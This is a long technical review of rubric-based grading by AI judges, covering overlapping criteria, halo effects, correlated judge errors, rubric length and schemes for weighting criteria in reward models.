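The criteria in a rubric with many yes-or-no items can overlap much less. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric like an exam. Each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and an answer of quality z meets it with probability Φ(a(z − b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer whose quality equals the difficulty has an even chance of meeting the criterion, and a larger a makes that chance rise more sharply with quality. A reward labeler using this method finds the z that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, given a prior that most answers are near average, instead of adding up points.

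The model is built on the assumption that verdicts are unrelated once quality is known. Yazdani and colleagues tested this assumption on verdicts from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 48 answers to each prompt. Across four datasets, the fitted quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of criteria. But there was little dependence to explain, since the average correlation between two verdicts was only .04 to .12.

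The medical rubrics had about 30 criteria, but within a group of answers to one prompt, 52% to 80% of the criteria usually gave every answer the same verdict and so could not affect a ranking by points. That leaves about 6 to 14 criteria on a 30-item rubric. At the medical average correlation of .04, those would be worth about 5 to 9 independent criteria. Identical verdicts therefore reduce the number of useful criteria on this rubric more than overlap does.

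The contrast with the consulting scores largely reflects which answers the researchers compared. The 48 answers came from one model and one prompt, so they probably differed less in overall quality than reports by three agents on 70 tasks. Criteria correlate more strongly when some answers are good on most criteria and others are bad on most. To measure how much a rubric's criteria overlap, a developer should therefore use the kind of answers the grader will compare.

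Yazdani and colleagues also cut each rubric into random halves and ranked the same answers with each half. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. With ordinary points, τ ranged from .12 to .27. Leaving ties aside, .27 means the two halves put only about 63% of pairs in the same order. Comparing two halves exaggerates the effect of halving a rubric, because both halves are imprecise. If the scores are roughly normal, either half would agree with the full rubric on about 82% of pairs and reverse the other 18%.

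Choosing criteria well reduces the loss from skipping some. The item-response method can estimate which unchecked criterion would add the most information about the current answers. On answers from trained models, it could skip 21% of the criteria and still produce training signals that correlated at .95 with those from the full rubric, while random selection could skip only 10%. The modest saving fits the low correlations between criteria, since most criteria carried some information of their own.

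A model trained with half of the criteria, chosen this way, satisfied nearly the same share of criteria on average as a model trained on points from the whole rubric, with a difference of at most 0.1 percentage points. Training on points from a random half did 2.3 percentage points worse. Each condition had only one training run, and the researchers measured success with rubric criteria, so the result shows that half of a rubric can stand in for the rest, but not whether readers would find the answers equally good.

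### When the grader creates the overlap

The fitted quality in the item-response model is whatever the verdicts have in common. If a grader's general liking for an answer raises its marks on every criterion, the fitted quality will include that liking too. Psychologists call this a *halo effect* and have long studied it in human raters. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) raises the same concern about AI graders, which often mix up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance.

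Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in 12 language models that scored 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies. The average correlation between a model's five scores ranged from .48 to .79, which corresponds to an effective number of criteria between 1.7 and 1.2. Much of this correlation could be genuine, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that accounts for each essay's overall quality, each grader's severity and each competency's difficulty. The residuals still correlated at .26 on average, and at .15 to .49 for individual graders.

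Asking about each competency in a separate request roughly halved the median leftover correlation across six cheaper models, from .31 to .16. The correlation fell for five of the six. If the leftovers are errors, averaging the five scores from a single request cancels them about as well as averaging 2.2 independent errors would. With separate requests, the equivalent number is 3.0. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* had each language model judge one criterion at a time in its main experiments to avoid halo.

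Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether AI graders show more halo than people. The planned comparison suggested that they might, but it compared Portuguese scores from the models with English scores from trained human raters. In a later check on the same two sets of English essays, the models' median halo was .19 and .37, while the human raters ranged from .36 to .59. The earlier calculation had put the human figures at .00 to .26, so the answer depends heavily on the statistical model.

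When a developer is trying to shorten a rubric, halo can make two criteria look redundant. The grader may fail to tell them apart even though a careful reader would often score them differently. Dropping one would then discard information that a better grader could have used. Before cutting a criterion because its scores correlate highly with another's, the developer can check whether the correlation stays high when the grader scores each criterion in a separate request.

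### Overlapping criteria and judges with shared errors

Research on panels of AI graders uses the same formula to estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the right answer for each of the 1,000 items. The models' errors correlated at .39 on average, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × .39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth no more than 2.6.

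The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Simulated judges with the same error rates but independent votes reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Methods that weight the judges by their estimated reliability recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even when Kohli supplied the right answers.

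In this study, ρ is the correlation between *errors*, and a high value is always bad. Between criteria, ρ is the correlation between *verdicts*, which comes partly from real differences in quality. Two criteria may agree because both identify the better answers, just as two perfect judges would agree on every item without sharing any errors.

A developer can reduce overlap between criteria by dropping one or by writing a new one about a neglected quality, but neither helps much with errors that a single grader makes across the whole rubric. If the grader treats a false medical claim as true, it may wrongly pass an answer on accuracy, safety and usefulness, and it would probably misjudge a fourth criterion that depends on the same claim. Kohli's results suggest that a second model would often make the same mistake.

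### Finding and removing duplicates

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists redundancy among nine ways a rubric can fail. It proposes checking whether a criterion adds any signal beyond the others, and whether the rubric would lose anything without it. A criterion that is a prerequisite for another does not count as redundant. For instance, an answer must name a drug to give its correct dose, but it can name the drug and get the dose wrong, so the two criteria separate three kinds of answer.

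They also have an automatic measure, which averages the similarity of criterion texts over all pairs that score at least .8, where 1 means identical. When the researchers deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in eight ways, the measure responded only to added duplicates.

Similar wording is an imperfect guide to redundant verdicts, though. For each pair of criteria, Yazdani and colleagues checked whether the verdicts agreed more than the fitted quality could explain. Among the most similarly worded pairs, 14% to 24% did, compared with 10% to 12% expected by chance. Most of these pairs were therefore not measurably redundant. Text similarity can also miss overlap between criteria that share no words, such as data integrity and execution precision in the consulting study. It is still useful when there are no verdicts to analyse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses it to group related criteria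 so that training can drop them together.

A more direct test is to remove criteria and measure the effect. *CDRRM* (2026) describes an experiment on rubrics, most with at least seven criteria, that language models had written. The researchers randomly hid one to three criteria from each training example, retrained a model that scores answers, and concluded from its accuracy that many criteria were redundant. But a criterion can also be dispensable because it is unrelated to quality. Testing the criterion alone would distinguish the two cases, because a redundant criterion predicts quality by itself and stops helping only when a similar one is present.

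In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue against removing near-duplicate criteria. Their method has a language model write criteria from five points of view: a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. It then pools the lists and deletes only criteria with identical text. They reason that similar criteria written independently from several points of view may show that a quality matters, and that merging those criteria would reduce its influence on the score.

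In one test, a language model merged overlapping criteria and removed conflicting ones, and accuracy at picking the better answer fell by 5 to 15 percentage points on one benchmark and by 8 to 15 on another. This is a large loss, but the test changed several things at once. The model may have deleted useful criteria as "conflicting" or written merged criteria that were harder to judge.

Another of their experiments suggests that pooling criteria from different roles helps more than pooling repeated runs of one writer. With a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, a rubric from one generic writer was 40% accurate on the first benchmark. Pooling five runs of the same writer raised accuracy to 44%, and pooling the five roles raised it to 51%. No single role did better than 38%, which is below the generic writer, so the roles probably did better together because their criteria overlapped less, as the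 formula would predict.

There seems to be little to gain from repeating a criterion in different words to average out a grader's random mistakes. When Yazdani and colleagues asked for each verdict three times, only 1.3% of verdicts differed from the majority. Sunkavalli found that repeated scoring made a grader's results more stable but no closer to human scores.

If a criterion is repeated because it matters more, a developer can instead keep one copy and give it a larger weight. The grader then judges it only once, and anyone reading the rubric can see how much it counts. Automatic schemes that discount correlated criteria, discussed below, would remove the extra influence whether the repetition was deliberate or accidental.

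## Do AI graders agree better with people when they use more criteria?

Adding a criterion may not bring an AI grader closer to people's judgments, even if the criterion covers something new, because the grader may apply it incorrectly. The effect of a longer rubric therefore depends on both what the criteria cover and how accurately the grader applies each one.

Rubrics for expert work now often have dozens of criteria. HealthBench has 57,237 physician-written criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, or about 11 per conversation, according to *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026). *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has 20 to 43 expert-written criteria for each of its 101 research tasks, with an average of 26. *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can find and fix flaws in software design proposals, has about 30 per task. Legal rubrics can be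 even longer. The four due-diligence tasks used to test the method in *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) have 58 to 73 criteria each. One criterion checks that the executive summary gives the total contract value of $43.2 million.

### What a wrong verdict costs

A grader's verdicts on a less important criterion can be a better guide to quality than its verdicts on a more important one, if it judges the lesser criterion more accurately. Suppose whether a criterion is truly met correlates with quality at r, and with the grader's verdicts at a. If the grader's mistakes are otherwise unrelated to quality, its verdicts correlate with quality at a × r. For an important criterion that the grader judges poorly (r = .50, a = .60), that correlation is .30. For a lesser criterion that it judges well (r = .35, a = .90), the correlation is slightly higher, at .32.

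If half of the answers meet the criterion, and the grader errs equally often on those that do and those that don't, then a equals 1 − 2e. Here e is the share of wrong verdicts, so an a of .60 means that 80% of the verdicts are right, and .90 means that 95% are. The same error rate lowers a more when nearly every answer meets the criterion. With 10% of verdicts wrong, a is .80 when half of the answers meet the criterion but .62 when nine in ten do.

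AI graders tend to agree with people more on factual checks than on matters of taste. In their comparison of language models with cheaper classifiers, Rao and Callison-Burch had three inexpensive 2026 models check whether students' chemistry answers contained particular points. The models agreed with the teaching assistants on 76 to 79% of verdicts. On four sets of dialogue ratings, they matched the human rating exactly 47 to 66% of the time. But a rating with several levels is harder to match than a yes-or-no verdict, and even the human raters matched the average of their colleagues only 62 to 73% of the time.

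Research plans are even harder to grade. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), three leading models judged such plans as a jury. Their majority verdict agreed with the experts' consensus at a Cohen's κ of .30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The criteria that a developer would add last may also be the hardest to judge. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch compared verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 931 criteria for research reports. The two graders agreed on 81% of verdicts for core and supporting criteria, but on 74% for criteria marked as nice to have. Two graders can agree and both be wrong, so these figures probably overstate the verdicts' accuracy.

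A longer rubric can be better even when a grader judges each criterion poorly, because mistakes on different criteria can average out. If those mistakes are independent, the formula for overlapping cues still applies, with a × r in place of r and a²ρ in place of ρ. Suppose each criterion correlates at .30 with quality and at .3 with the others. Ten criteria judged with an a of .60 then predict quality as well as three judged perfectly, with a correlation of .41 in both cases. At either level of accuracy, the correlation approaches .55 as more criteria are added. Mistakes that a grader repeats across the whole rubric, such as those caused by a halo effect, don't average out.

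A weak criterion can still make a tally worse. Suppose k unrelated criteria correlate with quality at r̄ on average, and the grader gives another unrelated one the same weight. The new one improves the total only if its own correlation exceeds

r̄ × (√(k(k + 1)) − k)

which is .41r̄ when k is 1 and approaches .50r̄ as the list grows. An addition has to be about half as informative as the average item already there. If ten criteria are worth .30 each, one whose true status correlates at .25 with quality, and which the grader judges with an a of .50, is worth .125 and slightly lowers accuracy.

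*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a similar model, in which the verdict on each criterion is the right answer multiplied by an "edge" μ, plus noise. It recommends adding criteria with a positive edge and pruning those that overlap, based on a bound on the grader's error rate. By the calculation above, though, a very small positive edge isn't enough to justify adding a criterion when all criteria have equal weight.

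### Yes, no or partly

Some rubrics allow partial credit. Sharma and colleagues had three AI graders score research reports with two possible verdicts (satisfied or not) and with three (adding "partially satisfied"), then compared their verdicts with those of nine human annotators. They measured agreement with macro F1, which averages a grader's accuracy over the types of verdict and reaches 1 when every verdict matches. Agreement was .72 to .76 with two possible verdicts and .53 to .57 with three.

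Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell answers apart. Part of the drop comes from the extra category, since random guessing would score .50 with two equally common verdicts and .33 with three. But the graders also beat that baseline by less when partial credit was available. The three research systems ranked in the same order with and without partial credit, and the gap between the best and the worst was slightly smaller with it (.11) than without it (.13).

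The wording of a criterion can matter as much as the number of possible verdicts. Adding short examples to each criterion raised macro F1 by 1 to 3 points on the yes-or-no scale. When a language model expanded and rephrased the experts' criteria, agreement fell by 19 to 22 points. Having a model lengthen a rubric may therefore harm the grader's verdicts more than the added detail helps.

### One overall score or several

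Graders give one overall score with a *holistic* rubric and a score on each criterion with an *analytic* one. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compared the two on school essays and instruction following.

The essays answered three writing prompts. Trained raters had given each essay an overall score, and a second dataset added human scores on five criteria for the first prompt and four for each of the other two. The instruction-following data contained five models' answers to each of 50 instructions. Three experts had rated every answer from 1 to 5 overall and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it met each part of the instruction.

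The graders, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B (both from 2024), scored the criteria either in one request ("batched") or in separate requests. An edited version of the analytic rubric used separate requests and added three scored examples and, where available, extra context.

The table gives Kendall's τ between the grader's scores and people's scores of the same kind. The essay figures for analytic rubrics are averages over the criteria.

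| Grader and task | Overall score | Criteria batched | Criteria separate | Separate, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, essay 1 | .44 | .44 | .45 | .54 |
| GPT-4o, essay 2 | .70 | .66 | .66 | .67 |
| GPT-4o, essay 3 | .63 | .58 | .58 | .62 |
| GPT-4o, instructions | .54 | .17 | .46 | .47 |
| Llama, essay 1 | .58 | .52 | .54 | .52 |
| Llama, essay 2 | .70 | .64 | .67 | .67 |
| Llama, essay 3 | .67 | .57 | .61 | .62 |
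| Llama, instructions | .47 | .17 | .45 | .43 |

Scoring separate criteria did not reliably make the graders agree better with people. It helped GPT-4o on the first essay, especially with examples, but agreement on overall scores was at least as high in every other row.

Huynh and colleagues suggest that complexity explains the difference. They count a rubric as more complex if the grader has to consider more criteria at once, if its score levels depend on one another, or if it leaves more ambiguity to resolve. Splitting up the overall rubric helped GPT-4o on the first essay, where the rubric had several criteria that required complicated decisions. It mostly didn't help on the other two essays, whose overall rubrics were simpler. They conclude that agreement tended to be lower when rubrics were more complex.

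The evidence for that explanation is weak. It comes from three essay prompts that differed in other ways, and Llama didn't fit the pattern. On the first essay, Llama's overall score agreed with people better than its score on any single criterion did. The experiment also didn't change the length of a rubric while holding everything else fixed.

The table also compares different kinds of agreement. Each analytic figure measures how well the grader matches people on one criterion, such as organization or word choice, while the holistic figure measures how well it matches their overall score. A grader could be mediocre on each of five criteria and still match people well on the total, because some of its mistakes would cancel out.

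To compare criterion scores with overall scores, Huynh and colleagues counted one essay as better only if it scored higher on at least one criterion and lower on none. They chose this rule because the two human datasets defined good writing differently; one scored conventions such as spelling, while the other told raters to ignore them. People's two sets of scores agreed at .59 to .68, and GPT-4o's, with separate requests and the full overall rubric, agreed at .76 to .84. The rule leaves a pair undecided whenever each essay scores higher on some criterion, so a weighted total might have agreed better with the overall scores. The models' greater consistency may also reflect a halo effect as much as a stable idea of good writing.

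### One request or many

Batching had the clearest effect on the instruction-following task, where τ fell to .17 for both models. They leaned heavily towards "yes" when they answered all the yes-or-no questions at once, but their answers were distributed more like people's when the questions were sent in separate requests.

Newer models seem less sensitive to whether they grade one criterion at a time or read the whole rubric at once. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both ways on 5,003 answer-criterion pairs from seven benchmarks with human judgments. They compared each model's accuracy with that of Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted verdict. The difference was significant in 8 of 27 comparisons with one criterion per request, and in 7 with the whole rubric.

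This is indirect evidence, since small changes in accuracy could leave those counts unchanged. A drop as large as GPT-4o's on the instruction-following task would probably have shifted them a lot. The whole-rubric runs were also done eight days after the others, and the model names did not specify fixed versions.

Grading with the whole rubric in one request cost roughly 45% less than sending a separate request for each criterion with the OpenAI and Google models, and 18% less with DeepSeek's. Separate requests multiply the number of calls by the number of criteria, but the cost rises by much less. They may still be worth the money when the individual scores matter, because they roughly halved the leftover halo in Sunkavalli's essay study.

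### Choosing which criteria to keep

If graders judge some criteria badly, a developer can drop those and keep the rest. Chen and colleagues do this without any human labels. They have at least three AI graders apply each criterion to a set of answers, count the answers on which all the graders agree, and estimate how reliably graders can judge the criterion as

(agreements + 1) / (answers + 2)

Katsikopoulos and colleagues used this same cautious estimate for cue validity. A criterion stays in the rubric if it scores at least .80.

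On a legal benchmark, this filter raised agreement between the graders' majority verdict and human verdicts from κ = .60 to .74. On financial decision tasks, it kept 286 of 624 criteria and raised κ from .85 to .97, but the reference verdicts there came from a language model rather than people.

The figures after filtering cover only the remaining criteria, so agreement rises partly because the contested ones were removed. The gain therefore doesn't show that the shorter rubric ranks answers more like people do. If the removed criteria measured something important, such as whether legal advice is sound, the filtered rubric would be more reliable but less complete.

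AI graders can also agree more with each other without agreeing more with experts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, split rubrics into smaller criteria, found those on which five AI graders disagreed most, and had a language model clarify them. On news summaries, agreement among the graders rose by .07 on Krippendorff's α, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement with experts barely changed, with τ falling by .007 (95% interval −.037 to .021). Before the clarification, presenting the rubric as a list of smaller criteria had slightly lowered agreement among the graders, from .58 to .56 on the summaries and from .38 to .36 on medical conversations.

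A stricter filter would keep only the criteria on which all graders agree for every answer, but Chen and colleagues show why this discards too many. If three graders each make independent mistakes on 4.5% of verdicts, they will agree on all ten answers in a set for only about a quarter of the criteria. The filter removes informative and uninformative criteria at the same rate, and removes more of both as the number of answers grows.

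Chen and colleagues also looked for the smallest set of criteria that could rank 15 research systems. They fitted an item-response model, similar to that of Yazdani and colleagues, and repeatedly added the criterion that gave the most new information about the systems. Their target was a correlation of .95 with the ranking from a separate half of the criteria. On financial decision tasks, reaching it took 49 criteria selected this way, compared with 131 selected at random. On tasks about reasoning from evidence, the numbers were 28 and 51.

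These totals cover a whole set of tasks, so they don't mean that each answer needs 49 criteria. The systems were also easy to rank because their overall scores ranged from less than 1% to 95%. When Chen and colleagues tried to rank individual legal answers, they could confidently rank one above the other in only 10% of pairs. A short rubric that ranks systems correctly may therefore be too coarse for comparing two answers.

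Removing duplicate criteria is difficult for language models, though it seems safer than removing contested ones. *Rubricon* (2026) describes several attempts to have models flag redundant criteria. Deleting every criterion that any call flagged also removed distinct ones, while deleting only those that every call flagged left duplicates behind. Neither approach consistently improved the rubrics. Fu and colleagues avoid merging redundant criteria partly because deciding which ones are redundant adds another model judgment with its own biases.

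*Auto-Rubric* (2025) instead shortens rubrics by comparing the text of their criteria. It draws criteria from individual pairs of answers with known preferences, represents each criterion as a vector, and keeps a core set whose vectors cover as much of the space as possible. This favours criteria with different meanings, but it does not directly measure whether they lead to different verdicts. The previous section showed that wording is an imperfect guide to that.

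### How well can a model pick out the important criteria?

Karkehabadi and colleagues separated two ways an automatic rubric can miss a requirement: the model may never write the criterion, or it may write it but rank it too low. For each of their four legal tasks, a language model searched the documents in five ways and produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria. On average, these covered 88% of the requirements in the experts' rubrics.

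The researchers then ranked the candidates without using the experts' rubric, scoring each by its average similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool. They reasoned that important requirements would come up repeatedly. For comparison, they built a second ranking that used the experts' rubric and always added the candidate that covered the most requirements still missing. Nobody could use this ranking in practice, but it shows how much a better choice of candidates could recover.

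| Criteria kept | Experts' requirements covered, label-free ranking | Covered, ranking that used the experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 20 | 14.4% | 66.2% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

At 60 criteria, about the length of the experts' own rubrics, the label-free ranking recovered 35% of the experts' requirements, although the pool contained 88% of them. The scoring rule probably causes much of this gap. It gives high scores to a candidate with many near-copies and to the copies themselves, so the top of the list is likely to contain near-duplicates.

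Ten well-chosen candidate criteria covered 45% of the expert rubrics, which averaged 62 items, so each candidate matched nearly three items on average. This may be because the experts' items overlap, the candidates are broader, or the matching was loose. A language model from the same family as the one that wrote the candidates did the matching, and Karkehabadi and colleagues did not have people check it.

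The study also can't show that a grader with 60 criteria agrees with people better than one with 30, because it measured only how much of the experts' lists the rubrics covered. A rubric could miss half of the experts' requirements and still rank answers well if most answers meet the missing ones or most fail them. Even with nearly all the requirements covered, the grader could rank answers badly by misjudging which ones each answer meets.

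Its most useful finding for rubric length is that searching the documents in a new way, such as going through the contract provisions one by one, raised coverage by 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria by the existing methods raised it by at most 1.5 points.

### Changing the number of criteria directly

A few experiments change the rubric and measure the effect on accuracy. The table leaves out the ones that report no overall figures.

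| Task | Rubric | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the image that people preferred | 1, 5, 10 or 20 criteria written per training pair | 69.8%, 70.2%, 72.1%, 74.4% |
| Picking the set of search results that people preferred | None | 68.7% |
| | Without criteria for faults | 72.8% |
| | Without fine sub-criteria | 74.3% |
| | Full | 79.3% |
| Deciding whether an AI agent completed a task on screen | None, either one of two parts, both parts | F1 of 80.7, 84.6, 86.6 |
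| Picking the preferred answer | Full | 95.65% |
| | Three versions with criteria deleted | 95.70%, 95.23%, 95.37% |

The image results from *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) are the closest to a true curve, and they were still rising at 20 criteria. However, that is the number of criteria a model wrote for each labelled training pair, before another step organised them into a hierarchy, not the number the grader checked for each image. The grader was also a small open 8-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one might need less guidance.

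*From Relevance to Utility* (2026) tested its search rubric on 2,000 pairs of result sets with human verdicts. The full rubric raised the grader's agreement with people by 10.6 points compared with asking it directly how useful the results were. Removing the criteria for faults reduced that gain by 6.5 points, and removing the fine sub-criteria reduced it by 5.0. The grader with the full rubric still disagreed with people on 21% of pairs, and in about half of those the results only partly met the user's need.

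The screen-task results come from *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (2026). One part of the rubric described success for a general category of task, and the other for the specific instruction. Either part alone added 3.9 points, and adding the other part gained another 2.0, so the gains were already diminishing. The target was whether the agent had succeeded, which is less subjective than a preference.

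The last rows, from *CDRRM*, show almost no change in accuracy, which is the basis for its finding that many criteria are redundant. At least four criteria usually remained after the random deletions, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.42 points. But accuracy with the full rubrics was already nearly 96%, so there were few hard cases where removing a criterion could have lowered it.

Much longer lists produced less consistent results. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) tested rubrics of 25, 50, 100 and 150 items, and a full version, for classifying models' reasoning. In mathematics and chemical engineering, performance generally improved with length. In coding, the 25-item rubric beat the 50- and 100-item rubrics but not the 150-item or full versions. The researchers suggest that a few items account for most coding failures.

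Adding criteria improves agreement most clearly in the image, search and screen-task experiments, and less consistently with the long rubrics for mathematics and chemical engineering. The gains level off in *CDRRM* and in the ranking of 15 research systems with a small set of chosen criteria. The signs of decline are weaker: GPT-4o's trouble with complex essay rubrics, the slight loss of agreement among Han and Kim's graders, and the dip in coding. None of these results shows agreement with people falling steadily as a rubric grows.

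The kind of criterion may matter more than the number, which would help explain why adding criteria improves agreement in some cases but levels off in others. Randomly deleting criteria from a list of seven or more rarely removes every check on a particular quality, but dropping all the criteria for faults leaves the search grader with no explicit reason to mark down a bad result. The legal study fits this explanation, since new search methods found many more of the experts' requirements than taking extra criteria from the old methods did.

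## Do the criteria need weights, or will equal weights do?

Research on judgment suggests that rubric writers can often weight all criteria equally. Equal weights frequently predicted new cases as well as regression weights did, partly because regression overfits small samples. It is also partly because moderately different weights rank objects in nearly the same order, an effect called the flat maximum.

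Overfitting is a smaller worry for rubrics because their weights are rarely fitted to data. By Dawes's rule of thumb, regression weights for 12 criteria would require 180 to 240 cases with known outcomes. Most criteria apply to a single prompt, so those cases would all have to be answers to that prompt, and few developers have such data. Instead, an expert or a language model usually sets the weights after reading the prompt and the criteria. These weights may be wrong, but not because of overfitting, so the case for equal weights depends on the flat maximum.

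How much accuracy equal weights lose depends on how unequal the right weights are. Suppose quality depends on ten uncorrelated criteria with the same spread, and one of them should get m times the weight of each of the others. The equally weighted sum of the criteria then has a correlation of (m + 9)/√(10(m² + 9)) with quality. The last column of the table assumes normally distributed scores.

| Right weight for the main criterion | Correlation of equal weights with quality | Pairs in the right order |
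|---|---|---|
| 2 | .96 | 92% |
| 3 | .89 | 85% |
| 5 | .76 | 77% |
| 10 | .58 | 70% |

A test score or a grade seldom makes all the other cues irrelevant, but one criterion in a rubric can. Overlap between criteria would make the choice of weights matter less, but Yazdani and colleagues found little of it across answers to the same prompt.

### Comparing criteria two at a time

Yang and colleagues give the example of a question about the capital of France. One answer correctly gives Paris. The other is wrong but scores higher with equal weights, because the rubric also rewards its heading and friendly closing.

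Their remedy is to have a language model, GPT-4.1 in the main tests, compare the criteria in pairs:

1. For each pair, the model decides which criterion should carry more weight for this prompt, or that neither should. It does this twice, with the criteria in both orders, and a preference counts only if the two decisions agree.
2. A table records each result as a ratio: a fixed number α, greater than 1, if the row's criterion matters more, 1/α if it matters less, and 1 otherwise.
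3. The weights are the table's *principal eigenvector*. Multiplying the table by these weights returns the same weights, all scaled up by one factor.
4. That factor equals the number of criteria if the ratios fit together perfectly, and exceeds it if they conflict, for instance when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the excess is too large, the model repeats the comparisons once with its earlier reasons in view. The new table replaces the old one only if it is more consistent.

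Suppose the Paris rubric had only three criteria, with correctness more important than either of two equally important style criteria. An α of 3 gives weights of .6, .2 and .2, so the correct answer wins by .6 to .4 against one that is better on both style criteria. An α of 2 gives weights of .5, .25 and .25, and the two answers tie.

The next table shows how often each set of weights picked the preferred answer on six benchmarks. All methods used the same criteria and verdicts, from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For the "direct" column, GPT-4.1 assigned all the weights at once. The "levels" are the coarse importance labels that Gunjal and colleagues used. The overlap discount is described below.

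| Benchmark | Equal | Direct | Levels | Overlap discount | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.2% | 78.0% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 60.4% | 61.0% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 76.3% | 77.2% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 81.5% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.6% | 74.4% | 76.2% |

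Pairwise weights scored 2.6 points higher than equal weights on average. Directly assigned weights averaged only 0.2 points higher and did worse than equal weights on two benchmarks. Weighing all the criteria together seems to be the difficult part. When GPT-4.1 compared every pair in a single request, accuracy on JudgeBench fell to 75.8%, which was also lower than with equal weights.

Yang and colleagues chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark. If they used the test pairs to choose them, the gains are somewhat inflated. Pairwise weights also helped their main grader more than any of the other four they tried. Across all five graders, the average gain from pairwise weights was 1.9 points, and results ranged from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 4.6.

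Comparing 12 criteria in pairs takes 132 requests, but the same weights can then be used for every answer to the prompt. Coarse levels gained 1.5 points on average without pairwise comparisons.

The benefit carried over to training. Yang and colleagues used the scores as rewards for three small Qwen models and evaluated each model on five measures. Pairwise weights beat equal weights in all 15 comparisons, by 1.0 to 4.6 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of single-turn instructions, the smallest model's length-adjusted win rate was 16.7% before training, 19.1% after training with equal weights and 23.5% after training with pairwise weights. But GPT-4.1 chose the weights and also judged the trained models, so part of the gain may reflect how GPT-4.1 in particular weighs the criteria.

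### Discounting criteria that overlap

The overlap discount, RRD-WU, comes from Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. They argue that weights assigned by a language model work well only if one criterion clearly dominates and the model can identify it. In open-ended tasks, they expect the useful information to be spread over many criteria, so they correct for overlap between criteria instead of judging how important each one is.

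The method needs no human labels. It estimates Σ, the covariance matrix of the verdicts on a set of answers, transforms the verdicts so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and adds them up with equal weights. This is the same as weighting the original verdicts by Σ^(−1/2) multiplied by a column of ones. If all criteria have the same variance, and m of them correlate at ρ with one another but not with the rest, each of the m gets a weight of 1/√(1 + (m − 1)ρ), compared with 1 for a criterion uncorrelated with all the others.

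The earlier medical rubric has one criterion for the diagnosis and three that reward advice to see a doctor. If those three correlate at .9, each gets a weight of .60, for a total of 1.8. With equal weights, an answer with the advice but the wrong diagnosis beat one with the right diagnosis but no advice by 3 to 1, and it still wins by 1.8 to 1. The discount removes only part of the repetition and ignores that the diagnosis is more important.

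In tests by Shen and colleagues with two graders and two benchmarks, the discount raised accuracy by 2.5 to 3.7 points over equal weights and by about one point over weights assigned by a language model. One benchmark had only 350 pairs, but the other had 10,200, so chance is unlikely to explain the gains there. When the search for new criteria ran longer, stopping after 20 rejected proposals instead of 15, accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.3% with equal weights but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with the discount.

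In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the discount scored one point below pairwise weighting on average and was within 0.3 points of it on two benchmarks. In training, it beat equal weights in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The discount and pairwise weighting address different problems, so a developer could reasonably try both.

### Giving less weight to uncertain verdicts

A grader may find it easy to check an answer's length and hard to tell whether its tone is empathetic. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) weights each criterion by how easy it is to judge. The grader checks each criterion six times, with the question worded differently each time. The more evenly its verdicts split, the less weight the criterion gets. To set the scale, the researchers compare how evenly the verdicts split with the grader's errors on about 2,000 verdicts for which they know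 the right answer.

Across three graders and five benchmarks, this gained 1.5 to 13.4 points over equal weights, with a median of 4.2. But taking a majority of six verdicts also improves the verdicts. When Pan and colleagues kept the original verdicts and changed only the weights, the gain was 0.8 to 3.1 points in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and 5.7 and 9.1 points in the other two.

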